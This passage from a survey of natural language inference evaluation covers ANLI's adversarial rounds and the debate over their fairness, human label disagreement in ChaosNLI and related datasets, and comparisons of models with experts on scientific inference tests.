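The verifiers failed to confirm the writer's label on 38% of the hypotheses that fooled the model in round 1, and on 51% in the other two rounds. Some of these hypotheses were probably unclear rather than mislabeled, and writers had a financial reason to try borderline cases. After verification, the linguist rejected only 2% to 3% of the labels, so verification seems to have worked well.

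Verification would work less well against a much stronger model. Suppose that each verifier is right 85% of the time, that their mistakes are independent, and that verifiers who misjudge a mislabelled item always choose the writer's label. If two votes out of three are enough to keep an item, about 1% of the labels in the finished set will be wrong when the attacked model is 90% accurate, and about 12% when it is 99% accurate. A test written against the stronger model would need more verifiers per item, or more accurate ones.

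### Whether such tests are fair to models

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting items that models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Their main worry is about incentives, because a new model can top the leaderboard by making different errors from the attacked model, even if it doesn't make fewer. The test has no items that would expose the new errors. A developer could even do this deliberately by excluding the attacked model's training text from pretraining.

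They also point out that the selection removes examples of what the attacked model already does well. If RoBERTa were good at simple comparisons, for example, few of them would reach the test, and a later model that was bad at them would lose almost no accuracy. They prefer large, carefully labelled tests that cover the full range of the task.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, looked for such bias in ANLI. They fine-tuned several models on SNLI and MultiNLI only. In rounds 2 and 3, most of the models scored near chance, though the largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer model, did better. RoBERTa, the model the writers had tried to fool, scored clearly below chance. Phang and colleagues do not draw strong conclusions from this result, because only two models in their comparison had served as targets.

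Nie and colleagues' published scores show a similar pattern. RoBERTa beat XLNet by 1.4 points on MultiNLI and by 6.2 points in round 1, where BERT was the target. When RoBERTa was the target, it trailed XLNet by 1.8 points in round 2 and 3.9 in round 3. The round 2 deficit is well within the margin of error and the round 3 deficit is close to it, so the penalty for being the target was probably real but modest once a model had trained on ANLI.

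Phang and colleagues also ran a larger experiment that filtered the existing SNLI and MultiNLI development sets instead of writing new items. They used each of 18 models in turn as the filter, discarding the items that simple classifiers could label correctly from that model's internal representations. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the items left after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and in almost every case a model ranked lower when it was the filter.

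Stronger filters also left more items on which the five original annotators had disagreed. Human scores on those items would presumably have fallen too, so some of the models' apparent failure comes from doubtful labels. This applies less to ANLI because, unlike in the filtered sets, people checked each item after it had fooled the model.

Kiela and colleagues, several of whom had worked on ANLI, accept many of these objections. They concede that a test obviously can't allow for models that do not exist yet. They recommend attacking a group of models with different designs, so that the items depend less on any one of them, and scoring new models on every earlier round and on good ordinary tests as well. They also defend the focus on failures, arguing that the worst case matters more than the average for a system that people rely on in a critical setting.

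Their first recommendation would reduce the disadvantage to a model of being the one attacked, but only ordinary tests would restore the kinds of items that all the attacked models handle well. The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to, since Bowman and Dahl would also accept occasional adversarial contests alongside conventional benchmarks.

### Tests that keep changing

Nie and colleagues meant ANLI to start a series. Whenever models mastered one round, people would write another to fool the new best model. Dynabench, a public website, put this into practice for inference and three other tasks. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) added a tool that let other researchers set up their own tasks.

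The site opened a fourth round of inference items, written to fool two models with different designs. The site's inference data totaled 170,294 examples, only about a thousand more than the first three rounds contain. Kiela and colleagues report a confirmed error rate of 33% for inference, which probably describes the new items alone, because the rate over the three ANLI rounds was under 10%. The passages were different, and the site was designed to attract linguists, whom its builders expected to find weaknesses better than crowd workers, so the higher rate does not mean that models had got worse.

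Adversarial rounds are expensive. A checked item cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MultiNLI and $1.00 for ANLI, and the price should rise as models become harder to fool. Scores from different rounds are also not directly comparable. Kiela and colleagues reply that machine translation researchers already accept this, because their contests use new texts every year.

Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of many rounds. They collected 20 rounds of hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs in three ways: with no model, with a fixed model, and with a model they retrained after every round. Each method produced 11,000 hypotheses before checking. They then trained models on each collection and tested them on the experts' items.

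Over the first four rounds, the ordinary hypotheses were the most useful for training. By the twentieth round, a model trained on hypotheses written against the updated model made 26% fewer errors than one trained on ordinary hypotheses. The adversarial hypotheses had more varied vocabulary and grammar and fewer artifacts, which probably explains the advantage.

This is good evidence that adversarial items make better training data in the long run, at least for a few familiar paragraphs, but it is not evidence against the complaint about adversarial tests. The researchers measured the improvement on a fixed test that experts had written without a model, the kind of test Bowman and Dahl prefer.

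### Scores from GPT-3 to 2026

In 2020, GPT-3 scored little above chance on ANLI with few-shot prompting, and Williams and colleagues suggested that the test might require "radically new ideas". Larger models and better training have since brought large gains without any obvious radical change in method. The table gives the main published results for round 3.

| Tested | Model | Solved examples in the prompt | Round 3 score |
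|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RoBERTa | None; fine-tuned | 44.4% accuracy |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of six base models | Varied | At most 70% accuracy |
| 2026 | Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 60.0 macro-F1 |
| 2026 | Gemma 3 27B | 24 | 66.8 macro-F1 |
| 2026 | Qwen 3 30B | 0 | 60.5 macro-F1 |
| 2026 | Phi-4 | 0 | 61.5 macro-F1 |
| 2026 | Qwen 3 4B, Gemma 3 4B, Phi-4-mini | 0 | 45.5 to 47.0 macro-F1 |

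The 2026 scores come from *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026), which studied whether a prompt of limited length should contain a few long examples or many short ones. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. It should usually be close to accuracy on ANLI because the labels are almost perfectly balanced, but it drops if a model rarely predicts one of them.

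Solved examples raised the accuracy of all six models by 2.4 to 6.8 points. These gains are slightly inflated because Perez and colleagues report the best of several prompt designs for each model. The smallest models stayed near 50% even with examples. RoBERTa scored about the same in 2019 after training on 163,000 ANLI items, whereas these models needed at most a few dozen examples.

None of these models is at the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B is a base model from 2024 and answered without reasoning first. Perez and colleagues tested small open models. We found no ANLI score for a leading reasoning model from 2025 or 2026.

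Such models would probably score well above 70%. Many ANLI items need a short chain of steps, such as working out an age from two dates or deciding which brother held office, and reasoning before answering helps with both. Memorised answers could also raise these models' scores, because the items have been public since 2019. Madaan and colleagues found no sign of this in their own two models, but the check was weak for ANLI because nearly every item shared a word sequence with the pretraining text, which left too few items without overlap for comparison.

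If we take the verifiers' 83.9% agreement in round 3 as an estimate of one person's accuracy, the best base model of 2024 was at least 14 points behind. A current model that scored in the mid-80s would match that figure. Researchers would have to give the test to a careful group of people before they could show that the model matched such a group.

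## ChaosNLI: items on which people disagree

ANLI's builders discarded a hypothesis when no two checkers agreed on its label. Discarding such items makes sense if disagreement comes from carelessness, but not if readers draw different conclusions from the same text. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested which explanation is right.

### Disagreement that more raters do not remove

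The researchers took 100 pairs from each of five inference datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and showed each pair to 50 crowd workers. Workers moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true" instead of picking a label. After removing unreliable workers, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement was only noise, in which case the ratings of a pair would scatter around a single value. For each pair, they fitted a single bell curve and a mixture that could use several curves to most of the ratings, then compared how well each predicted ten ratings they had held back. One curve was enough for most pairs, but for about 20%, the mixture gave a second curve more than a fifth of the weight. Extra curves generally improved the predictions, which they would not do if they were accidents of the sample.

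Some of these splits among raters are about what a word means, such as whether swatting something has to be forceful or whether a thing must be true if someone "confesses" it.

The researchers tested whether raters disagreed only because a single sentence gave too little context, and found that disagreement grew with more context. They made hypotheses by changing one word in sentences from Wikipedia, then collected ratings for the two words alone, for the two sentences, and for the hypothesis with the whole paragraph. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for the words, 0.41 for the sentences, and 0.56 with the paragraph. For instance, raters mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, many thought the text ruled picnicking out, while a smaller group stayed neutral.

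Fatigue may explain part of the increase, since paragraphs take more effort to read. Tired raters should give more scattered answers but not form separate clusters. Clustering, measured by the mixture's advantage over the single curve, roughly doubled between words and sentences but hardly changed between sentences and paragraphs. The experiment therefore gives no sign that context removes disagreement, but it is only weak evidence that long passages create more of it.

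### How ChaosNLI's items were chosen

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels for each of 4,645 items, or 464,500 labels in total. It includes 1,514 items from SNLI's development set and 1,599 from MultiNLI's matched development set, all labeled with the usual three options. The other 1,532 items are the whole development set of αNLI, a two-option test in which people choose the hypothesis that better explains how one event led to another.

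From SNLI and MultiNLI, Nie and colleagues took only items on which exactly three of the five original labels agreed. These items make up about 15% of the two development sets, and people disagree about them much more than about the rest. In a pilot, the researchers collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which the original five annotators had been unanimous. They measured how spread out the labels were using entropy, which ranges from 0 when everyone agrees to about 1.58 when all three labels are equally common. The average was 0.31 for the pilot items, compared with 0.80 for ChaosNLI's SNLI items. A model's accuracy on ChaosNLI is therefore not comparable with its accuracy on the full datasets.

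The researchers could not screen workers by how often they agreed with each other, because they wanted to measure disagreement. They tested workers on clear items, on which more than 95% of 50 earlier workers had chosen the same label. About 40% of applicants for the SNLI and MultiNLI work failed an entry test of five such items. The researchers also hid more clear items in the real work and blocked anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 75%. Accuracy on these hidden items levelled off at about 92%, so a few stray labels among 100 do not show that an item is ambiguous.

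| Premise | Hypothesis | Original gold label | 100 new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person glides with a huge parachute at sunrise. | The person is falling to safety. | Entailment | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones. | She is listening to music. | Entailment | 93 neutral, 7 entailment |
| Adrin's hands are cocking back a pair of pistols. | Adrin is preparing to fire. | Neutral | 94 entailment, 5 neutral, 1 contradiction |

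The table shortens the sentences. In the last two rows, nearly all the annotators rejected the original gold label. The majority of the 100 annotators differed from the original label on 25% of the relabelled SNLI items and 32% of the relabelled MultiNLI items. That is 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets, assuming the items ChaosNLI didn't relabel would have kept their labels.

A change rate of 32% does not mean that the first annotators were careless. Suppose that a share $p$ of all readers prefers one label and the rest prefer another. Five random readers split three to two for the more popular label with probability $10p^3(1-p)^2$, and three to two against it with probability $10p^2(1-p)^3$. Given that the vote was three to two, the chance that it favoured the more popular label is

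$$\frac{p^3(1-p)^2}{p^3(1-p)^2 + p^2(1-p)^3} = p.$$

If readers typically split about two to one on these items, around a third of the three-to-two votes will, by chance alone, favor the label that fewer readers would choose.

### One person, two people and a vote of five

In one MultiNLI item, the premise is "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit". The hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. Of the 100 workers, 69 chose contradiction and 31 chose neutral.

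A person picked at random from this population matches the majority label 69% of the time. A vote of five matches it more often:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.69^k\, 0.31^{5-k} \approx 0.82$$

Two people chosen at random give the same label only $0.69^2 + 0.31^2 \approx 57\%$ of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other splits.

| How readers split between two labels | One person matches the majority | A vote of five matches it | Two people agree |
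|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 5 | 95% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | 94% | 68% |
| 69 to 31 | 69% | 82% | 57% |
| 55 to 45 | 55% | 59% | 51% |

On a test of items like the one about Cuba, a typical person would score 69% and a vote of five people would score 82%. A model that always gave the most popular answer would score 100%, even though nearly a third of readers would reject each answer. A pooled human baseline, such as the vote of five behind GLUE's 92%, therefore overstates the score of a typical person. The gap between the two scores is small when nearly all readers agree and largest when the split is moderately uneven.

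Pooling removes careless answers, which is usually desirable, but it also removes the reasonable answers of a minority. A model can then score higher than individual people just by giving the majority answer more often than they do.

### The same answers marked against two sets of labels

Madaan and colleagues used ChaosNLI to test whether newer models were making real mistakes. They gave their six base models each item as a multiple-choice question and scored the answers twice, against the original gold label and against the majority of the 100 ChaosNLI labels. The table shows the results on the MultiNLI items, along with two results from Nie and colleagues. One is for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on SNLI and MultiNLI. The other is for the majority vote of a separate group of 100 people, who labelled 200 of the items.

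| Accuracy on ChaosNLI's MultiNLI items (%) | Original labels | Majority of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 67.4 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.0 | 51.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.2 | 67.0 |
| Second group of 100 people | 66 | 86 |

Llama 3.1 405B scores two points below the vote of 100 people against the original labels and 16 points below it against the new ones. The two-point gap is well within the human score's margin of error of nearly seven points. The model gave the same answers both times, so the change of labels alone accounts for the wider gap.

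The new labels are the better standard because 100 people represent typical readers far more reliably than five do. So many of the original labels were decided by chance in a three-to-two vote, which neither people nor models could predict, that the gap was hidden. The 86% is also close to the best score a model could be expected to reach, because on evenly split items the majority can change from one group of 100 to the next.

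The largest models gained 6 to 10 points from the relabelling, while the smaller models' scores changed little. RoBERTa lost 4 points, perhaps because it had learned the original annotators' habits from the MultiNLI training data. But RoBERTa gained 4 points on the SNLI items, so this explanation is uncertain.

Accuracy also depended heavily on how much people agreed. Nie and colleagues found that fine-tuned models correctly labeled about 90% of the items with the most agreement, but only about half of those with the least. Always giving the most common label would have done about as well on the low-agreement items.

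The Cuba item was one of the 40 MultiNLI "errors" in Madaan and colleagues' audit of Llama 3.1 405B. They found all 40 at least somewhat ambiguous. On the Cuba item, the model answered neutral, as 31 people did. A model can also get credit for an answer that most people reject. In another item, the premise is "Sorry but that's how it is" and the hypothesis is that there are no apologies about it. The model chose contradiction, which matches the original gold label, but only 40 people chose contradiction, while 48 chose entailment.

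The audit is suggestive rather than conclusive. The errors that the paper prints come from ChaosNLI, and if all 40 did, the way Nie and colleagues chose the items guaranteed some disagreement. The researchers also did not read a comparable set of correct answers, many of which might have looked ambiguous too.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of opinions

Accuracy depends only on a model's top answer. But a model gives every label a probability, and researchers can compare these probabilities with the label distribution, the share of people who chose each label. The usual measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ with average $m = (p+q)/2$, it is

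$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and largest when they have no label in common. Nie and colleagues report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which can reach about 0.83 with natural logarithms. The table gives this distance for four imaginary models on the Cuba item, where people's labels were 0% entailment, 31% neutral and 69% contradiction.

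| Model's probabilities (entailment, neutral, contradiction) | Distance from people | Is the top answer the majority's? |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 40%, 60% | 0.07 | Yes |
| 0%, 69%, 31% | 0.27 | No |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.35 | Yes |
| A third each | 0.38 | No top answer |

The model that is certain of the majority answer is further from the distribution of people's answers than the model that favours the minority answer, because it gives no probability to the answers of the 31 people who disagreed. A model can therefore become more accurate while moving further from that distribution.

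On the MultiNLI items, the fine-tuned models of 2020 all had an average distance of 0.31 to 0.32 from the human label distributions, slightly worse than the 0.30 from giving each label a probability of one third. On the SNLI items, they scored 0.22 to 0.24, better than the 0.38 for equal thirds. Larger versions of the same model were more accurate on both sets, but on MultiNLI they were slightly further from the human distributions. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had already found that BERT could be certain where raters were split and unsure where they agreed.

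The two groups of 100 people were only 0.07 apart on MultiNLI and 0.06 apart on SNLI. Random sampling explains nearly all of that, because two samples of 100 from one population will be about 0.06 apart on average when all three labels are in use. The way people split on an item is therefore very stable, at least among crowd workers with the same instructions, and much more stable than a gold label based on five votes.

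Madaan and colleagues found that their six base models were closer to people than BERT or an equal split across the three labels, but much further away than the second human group. The distance shrank with model size and over the course of training. The improvement over BERT is probably partly due to fine-tuning on one gold label per item, which rewards a model for being nearly certain and which the base models did not have. The result may not apply to the chat and reasoning models that people use, which Madaan and colleagues did not test.

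### Mistakes and reasonable alternatives

A label that few people choose may be a mistake or a reasonable reading of the item. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to tell the two apart by asking annotators to reconsider their own answers. Four annotators, most of them master's students in computational linguistics, labelled 500 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI items. They could give several labels per item and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's reasons, including their own, without names and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepted their own reason.

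In one example, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two of the four annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no maximum. Another chose entailment, apparently after misreading the price, and the fourth chose contradiction because 5 cents is not $5. The last two withdrew their answers in the second round, which left neutral as the only valid label. However, two of the other three annotators accepted the reason for contradiction, even though the annotator who wrote it had rejected it.

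Across the 500 items, the annotators gave 878 different labels, of which 129 (15%) were errors by this definition. The paper also reports self-identified errors in 188 items (37.6%). That figure must count every item with at least one withdrawn reason, because 129 wrong labels can affect at most 129 items.

Removing the errors reduced the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. If each item has at least one valid label, errors account for about a third of the extra labels. Requiring approval from at least two of the other three annotators instead reduced the average to 1.28. Real variation remains under both criteria, but the amount depends on who judges what counts as an error. The second round may also overcount errors, because someone who reads three opposing reasons can be persuaded to drop a defensible answer.

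Rarity was a poor guide to error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 workers had chosen them, and only 35 of the 100 rarest were errors. When they ranked the labels by how few approvals their reasons received from the other annotators, 47 of the top 100 were errors. GPT-4, which also read the reasons, picked out 46 in its top 100, so even a model from 2023 was about as good as people at finding the most obvious errors. Over the whole ranking, its average precision was only 31%, compared with 47% for the annotators' approvals.

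People can also differ consistently without making mistakes. Someone who wants near-certainty before choosing entailment will disagree on many items with readers who require less. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labels as imperfect measurements and uses VariErr's two rounds to separate these stable differences from the difficulty of the items.

### Unclear reference and other causes

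Some disagreement may come from a missing instruction. SNLI's annotators assumed that both sentences described the same event, but ChaosNLI's workers had to decide this for themselves. Sihao Chen and colleagues, who built RefNLI to test this convention, read 500 SNLI items and 500 MultiNLI items from ChaosNLI. In 47% of the SNLI items and 46% of the MultiNLI items, it was unclear whether the premise and hypothesis referred to the same thing.

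RefNLI has a fourth label, "ambiguous", for pairs whose answer depends on whether the premise and hypothesis refer to the same thing. In one pair, the hypothesis is that Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001, and the premise is that "he" made his debut with a film in 2009. The premise contradicts the hypothesis if "he" is Khan and is irrelevant otherwise.

Chen and colleagues conclude that unclear reference partly explains why people split between neutral and contradiction. Their main evidence is the correlation across items between the vote counts for two labels, which they take to be closer to −1 when people distinguish the labels well. But this correlation does not measure disagreement. It is −1 if everyone chooses neutral on one item and contradiction on another, and also if the votes split 60 to 40 on one item and 40 to 60 on the other. Their figures also do not fit their conclusion,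 because on both datasets the correlation between neutral and contradiction was closer to −1 on the unclear items than on the clear ones, which on their reading would mean less confusion.

Better evidence is that neutral was more often the majority label when the reference was unclear, as one would expect if some workers did not assume a shared event. To estimate how much disagreement unclear reference causes, researchers would also need to know how often it occurs in items on which everyone agrees.

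Logical words explain very little of why people disagree more on some items than on others. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, used a program to tag negation, quantifiers and similar words in ChaosNLI's 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI items. Whether a hypothesis contained words that block or reverse ordinary upward inference explained 3% to 4% of the variation in entropy between items. Adding more detailed features raised this to only 5%. These shares might differ in the full datasets, because ChaosNLI leaves out most of the items on which people agree.

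One of Choi's examples has none of those words. The premise is that tourist information offices can be very helpful, and the hypothesis is that some of them are very unhelpful. The votes were 25 for entailment, 49 for neutral and 26 for contradiction. Logically, the premise neither implies nor rules out the hypothesis, but "can be" may suggest to some readers that the offices often aren't helpful, while others read it only as praise.

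### Whether reasoning models predict disagreement

Reasoning before answering could lead a model to consider several readings of a sentence, or to settle on one. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI, comparing their label probabilities before and after reasoning. On the MultiNLI items, reasoning brought six of the seven closer to people's label distribution but lowered the accuracy of five. One Qwen model's distribution moved closer to people's while its accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.4%. On the SNLI items, reasoning made all seven models more accurate.

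The researchers then gave each model the reasoning written by the others. On MultiNLI, the choice of reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy but only 9% of the variation in distance from people. Most of the variation in distance depended on which model read the text. The reasoning largely determined a model's top answer but had little effect on how the model divided the remaining probability.

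Their distances are not comparable with Nie and colleagues' figures because they computed each model's probabilities by dividing its raw scores by their total, which usually makes a distribution much flatter than the standard method does. Their result about reasoning text held when they used the standard method.

Training a model to reason may have a different effect from letting it reason. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 models with chat models built on the same base models. The R1 models had learned to reason from problems with a single checkable answer. The tasks were detecting hate speech, classifying emotions and choosing between chatbot replies, and the prompts included an instruction to consider possible disagreement.

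The reasoning models predicted the split in people's answers better than the ordinary chat models in 62% of comparisons on a random sample of items, but in only 18% on items where people were sharply divided. But asking the chat models to think step by step improved their predictions on the divided items in 70% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one right answer makes models overlook legitimate differences of opinion.

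The two studies are compatible because one compares the same model before and after reasoning, and the other compares differently trained models. The second study has no inference items, so it is only indirect evidence about NLI. Both used open models from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest models of late 2026 could behave differently.

### Majority, distribution or guideline

It is still unclear what a model should answer when 69 people choose one label and 31 another. The usual definition of the task supports the majority label, because it relies on the judgment of a typical reader. The majority label is also practical, since many applications need a single answer. But it becomes arbitrary as the split approaches even. On the parachute item, one more vote either way would have decided the gold label, and Madaan and colleagues doubt that a model should always give the majority label in such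 cases.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue that models should predict the full distribution of labels, so that whatever system uses the inferences can decide how to treat contested ones, and Nie and colleagues agree. Collecting enough labels would be expensive. Nie and colleagues paid up to 50 cents for ten labels, so 100 labels cost up to $5 per item, or about $50,000 for a development set of 10,000 items. The distribution also includes people's slips, and it might change with a different group of people or clearer instructions. Individuals don't match it either. Someone who is sure that the Cuba item is a contradiction is at a distance of 0.35 from the crowd. A low distance therefore shows that a model predicts a population well, but doesn't show that it reads better than a person.

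A stated guideline would settle the correct label for many items in advance. Annie Zaenen and colleagues argued for more precise definitions in 2005, soon after the first entailment contest. Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that the task should be natural for untrained people and cover the inferences they make in practice, and the large datasets mostly use his approach. The correct label under a guideline can differ from the majority's. For example, if only what the text states counts, the Cuba item is neutral, because the speaker never says whether annexation is a good idea. Llama 3.1 405B's answer would then be correct, unlike those of 69 of the 100 people.

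The best way to compare people with models depends on why people disagree. Whether two sentences describe the same event and how probable an inference has to be are conventions, so a test should state them to both people and models. If a large group still splits once the conventions are stated, neither answer is simply wrong, and the distribution of answers is the fairer target. Accuracy is most meaningful on the remaining items, where nearly everyone agrees. In 2020, fine-tuned models already got about 90% of ChaosNLI's most agreed-upon items right.

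## Scientific papers: which people should models be compared with

When test sentences come from a scientific paper, such as one on computer memory, the gap between models and people depends on which people take the test, because some readers know the subject and others do not. By contrast, ChaosNLI's crowd workers could judge as well as anyone whether a woman wearing headphones is listening to music.

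### Labels from linking phrases

Sadat and Caragea (2024) built *MSciNLI* from 132,320 sentence pairs in computer science papers on hardware, networks, software engineering, security and machine learning. They used existing sentences rather than having people write hypotheses. They found neighbouring sentences where the second began with a linking phrase, labelled each pair based on that phrase, and then deleted the phrase. For neutral pairs, they combined sentences from different parts of the same paper.

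The table shortens one example of each label.

| Deleted phrase | First sentence | Second sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| However | Studies suggest that our brains perform causal inference. | Nobody has easily found a simple, biologically plausible way for neurons to do it. | Contrasting |
| Thus | Uneven data traffic leaves network resources badly underused. | It is important to understand how the traffic is distributed. | Reasoning |
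| That is | Tightly packed memory cells interfere with each other thermally during writing. | The heat from writing one cell may disturb its neighbours. | Entailment |
| None | An app keeps its password database in a folder that only it should access. | A bounded domain cannot have more permissions than its parent. | Neutral |

These labels differ from the usual three, and none covers contradiction, presumably because authors rarely contradict themselves from one sentence to the next. In the contrasting and reasoning pairs above, the second sentence could be true or false given the first, so both pairs would probably count as neutral in an ordinary NLI test.

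Even "entailment" is looser than usual, because it covers pairs in which one sentence is a more specific version of the other. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (Shaik, Sadat and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same labels, gives an example from psychology. The first sentence says that binge eating disorder in one or both parents was associated with their children's development. The second says that a diagnosis in both parents had a direct effect on infants' emotional problems. The gold label is entailment, although an association does not establish a direct effect. These tests therefore measure whether a reader can follow the steps of a scientific argument, a skill related to ordinary inference but distinct from it.

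The 127,320 training pairs keep the labels from the linking phrases. For the test and development sets, three computer science undergraduates labelled 6,992 pairs without seeing the phrases. Sadat and Caragea kept only pairs for which the undergraduates' majority label matched the label from the phrase. These labels matched for 88% of the 6,992 pairs.

### Twelve points behind experts, three behind non-experts

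To estimate human performance, Sadat and Caragea hired three experts with a background in the relevant fields and three people without one, none of whom had helped build the dataset. Both groups trained as the undergraduates had, on three practice batches with feedback after each. They then relabelled a small random sample of the test set.

The main measure is macro-F1, here the average over four labels. For each label, F1 combines precision $P$ (how often a reader's answers with that label are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of the label's items that the reader finds):

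$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

RoBERTa, for instance, found 67% of the reasoning pairs and was right 75% of the time when it gave that label, for an F1 of about 71. Random guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 25.

| | Macro-F1 | How they learned the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 89.3 | Practice with feedback |
| Non-experts | 79.8 | Practice with feedback |
| RoBERTa | 77.2 | 127,320 training pairs |
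| Llama-2 13B | 51.8 | Four examples in the prompt |

RoBERTa is 12.1 points behind the experts but only 2.6 behind the non-experts. Since both groups had the same training, the gap of about 10 points between them probably comes from the experts' knowledge of the subject. In the neutral example above, a reader who has never heard of permission domains could easily assume that the two security sentences belong together.

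The smaller gap is too uncertain to show that non-experts are better than RoBERTa. The non-experts' scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so the average of three people has a standard error of $4.4/\sqrt{3} \approx 2.6$ points, which is as large as the gap. With that average and spread, at least one of the three must have scored about 77.2 or lower, so RoBERTa did at least as well as that person. The experts' scores varied by only 1.2 points, which makes the 12-point gap much more certain, although three people is still a small sample.

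These scores, like those on HANS, are averages for individuals, and scoring a majority vote instead could matter as much as expertise. The non-experts' average accuracy was 79.5%. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of the three would be right on about 89% of items, which is the accuracy of a single expert. The real gain would probably be smaller, because non-experts lack the same knowledge and so share many mistakes. But RoBERTa would still trail the vote by more than the 2.6 points by which it trails the non-experts' average.

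Surface clues also helped RoBERTa somewhat. Shaik and colleagues fine-tuned it on MSciNLI and an earlier dataset of the same kind, then tested it on their own items without the first sentence. It scored 54.6, compared with 78.1 when given both sentences. The lower score is still more than twice what guessing would give, although they conclude that their dataset has no hypothesis-only artifacts. Deleting "however" does not remove every sign of a contrast. In one of their engineering items, the second sentence is about how nobody has explored how well a method works for construction waste, and a reader can guess from this alone that it describes a limitation.

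### Later models on specialist text

Shaik and colleagues took the pairs in their dataset, MisMatched, from psychology, engineering and public health. The dataset has 2,400 test items and no training set, so they fine-tuned small models on the computer science pairs and gave large models four examples in the prompt.

| Model | Macro-F1 on MisMatched |
|---|---|
| SciBERT, fine-tuned | 78.2 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 78.1 |
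| Gemini 1.5 Pro, four examples | 63.0 |
| GPT-4o, four examples | 62.7 |
| Phi-3 Medium, four examples | 57.2 |
| Llama-2 13B, four examples | 47.1 |

SciBERT is a version of BERT pretrained on scientific papers. Both fine-tuned models did about as well on the new sciences as on computer science. However, the labels and the method of collecting pairs had not changed, so the models only had to recognise the same relations in new subjects.

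The large models probably scored low largely because the labels are unusual. GPT-4o's score rose from 50.3 with no examples to 62.7 with four. The wording of the prompt also matters. With four examples, Llama-2 scored 26.2 on MSciNLI when it chose between the names of the labels, and 51.8 when it chose between their definitions. Mistral 7B scored 45.5 with the names and 30.2 with the definitions. Shaik and colleagues used the wording that had worked better for Llama-2, which may not be best for GPT-4o or Gemini.

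The MisMatched paper compares the models only with each other. Experts scored about 89 on MSciNLI. If they would score about the same on MisMatched, SciBERT was 11 points behind them and the best prompted model was 26 points behind. That assumption is reasonable, because the annotators of the two datasets agreed with each other about equally often, but nobody has tested it.

Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, tested models on specialist labelling in finance, law and biomedicine. The tasks are not NLI, but they also require a model to apply a fixed set of labels to technical text. The models labelled 200 items from each of five datasets and received the same guidelines as the original experts. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest average, 68.7%, among the models that answered directly. It scored 86.5% on one legal dataset and 47.0% on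 the other.

More reasoning brought little benefit. Asking four models to think step by step lowered each model's average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Two models trained to reason, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usually scored only slightly higher than the best of the other models.

Tseng and colleagues see a notable gap between models and experts, but they did not measure how well an expert does on the same items. Several experts had agreed on the gold labels, and a single expert would not match them every time. On MSciNLI, individual experts scored 89 out of 100. A model at 68.7% may be well behind an expert on average, but without a human score, readers cannot tell whether 47.0% on the second legal dataset reflects a weak model or a task that experts also find hard.

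The newest models in these studies date from early 2025. No scores on MSciNLI or MisMatched appear to have been published for the leading models of 2026, so it is unknown whether the gap between experts and models remains. The gap has probably narrowed, given how much models have improved on other reading tests.

### The puzzle statements

The way researchers test people can also affect how models compare with them. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) asked seven models questions about short texts. People outperformed the models, and the researchers concluded that models do not understand language as people do.

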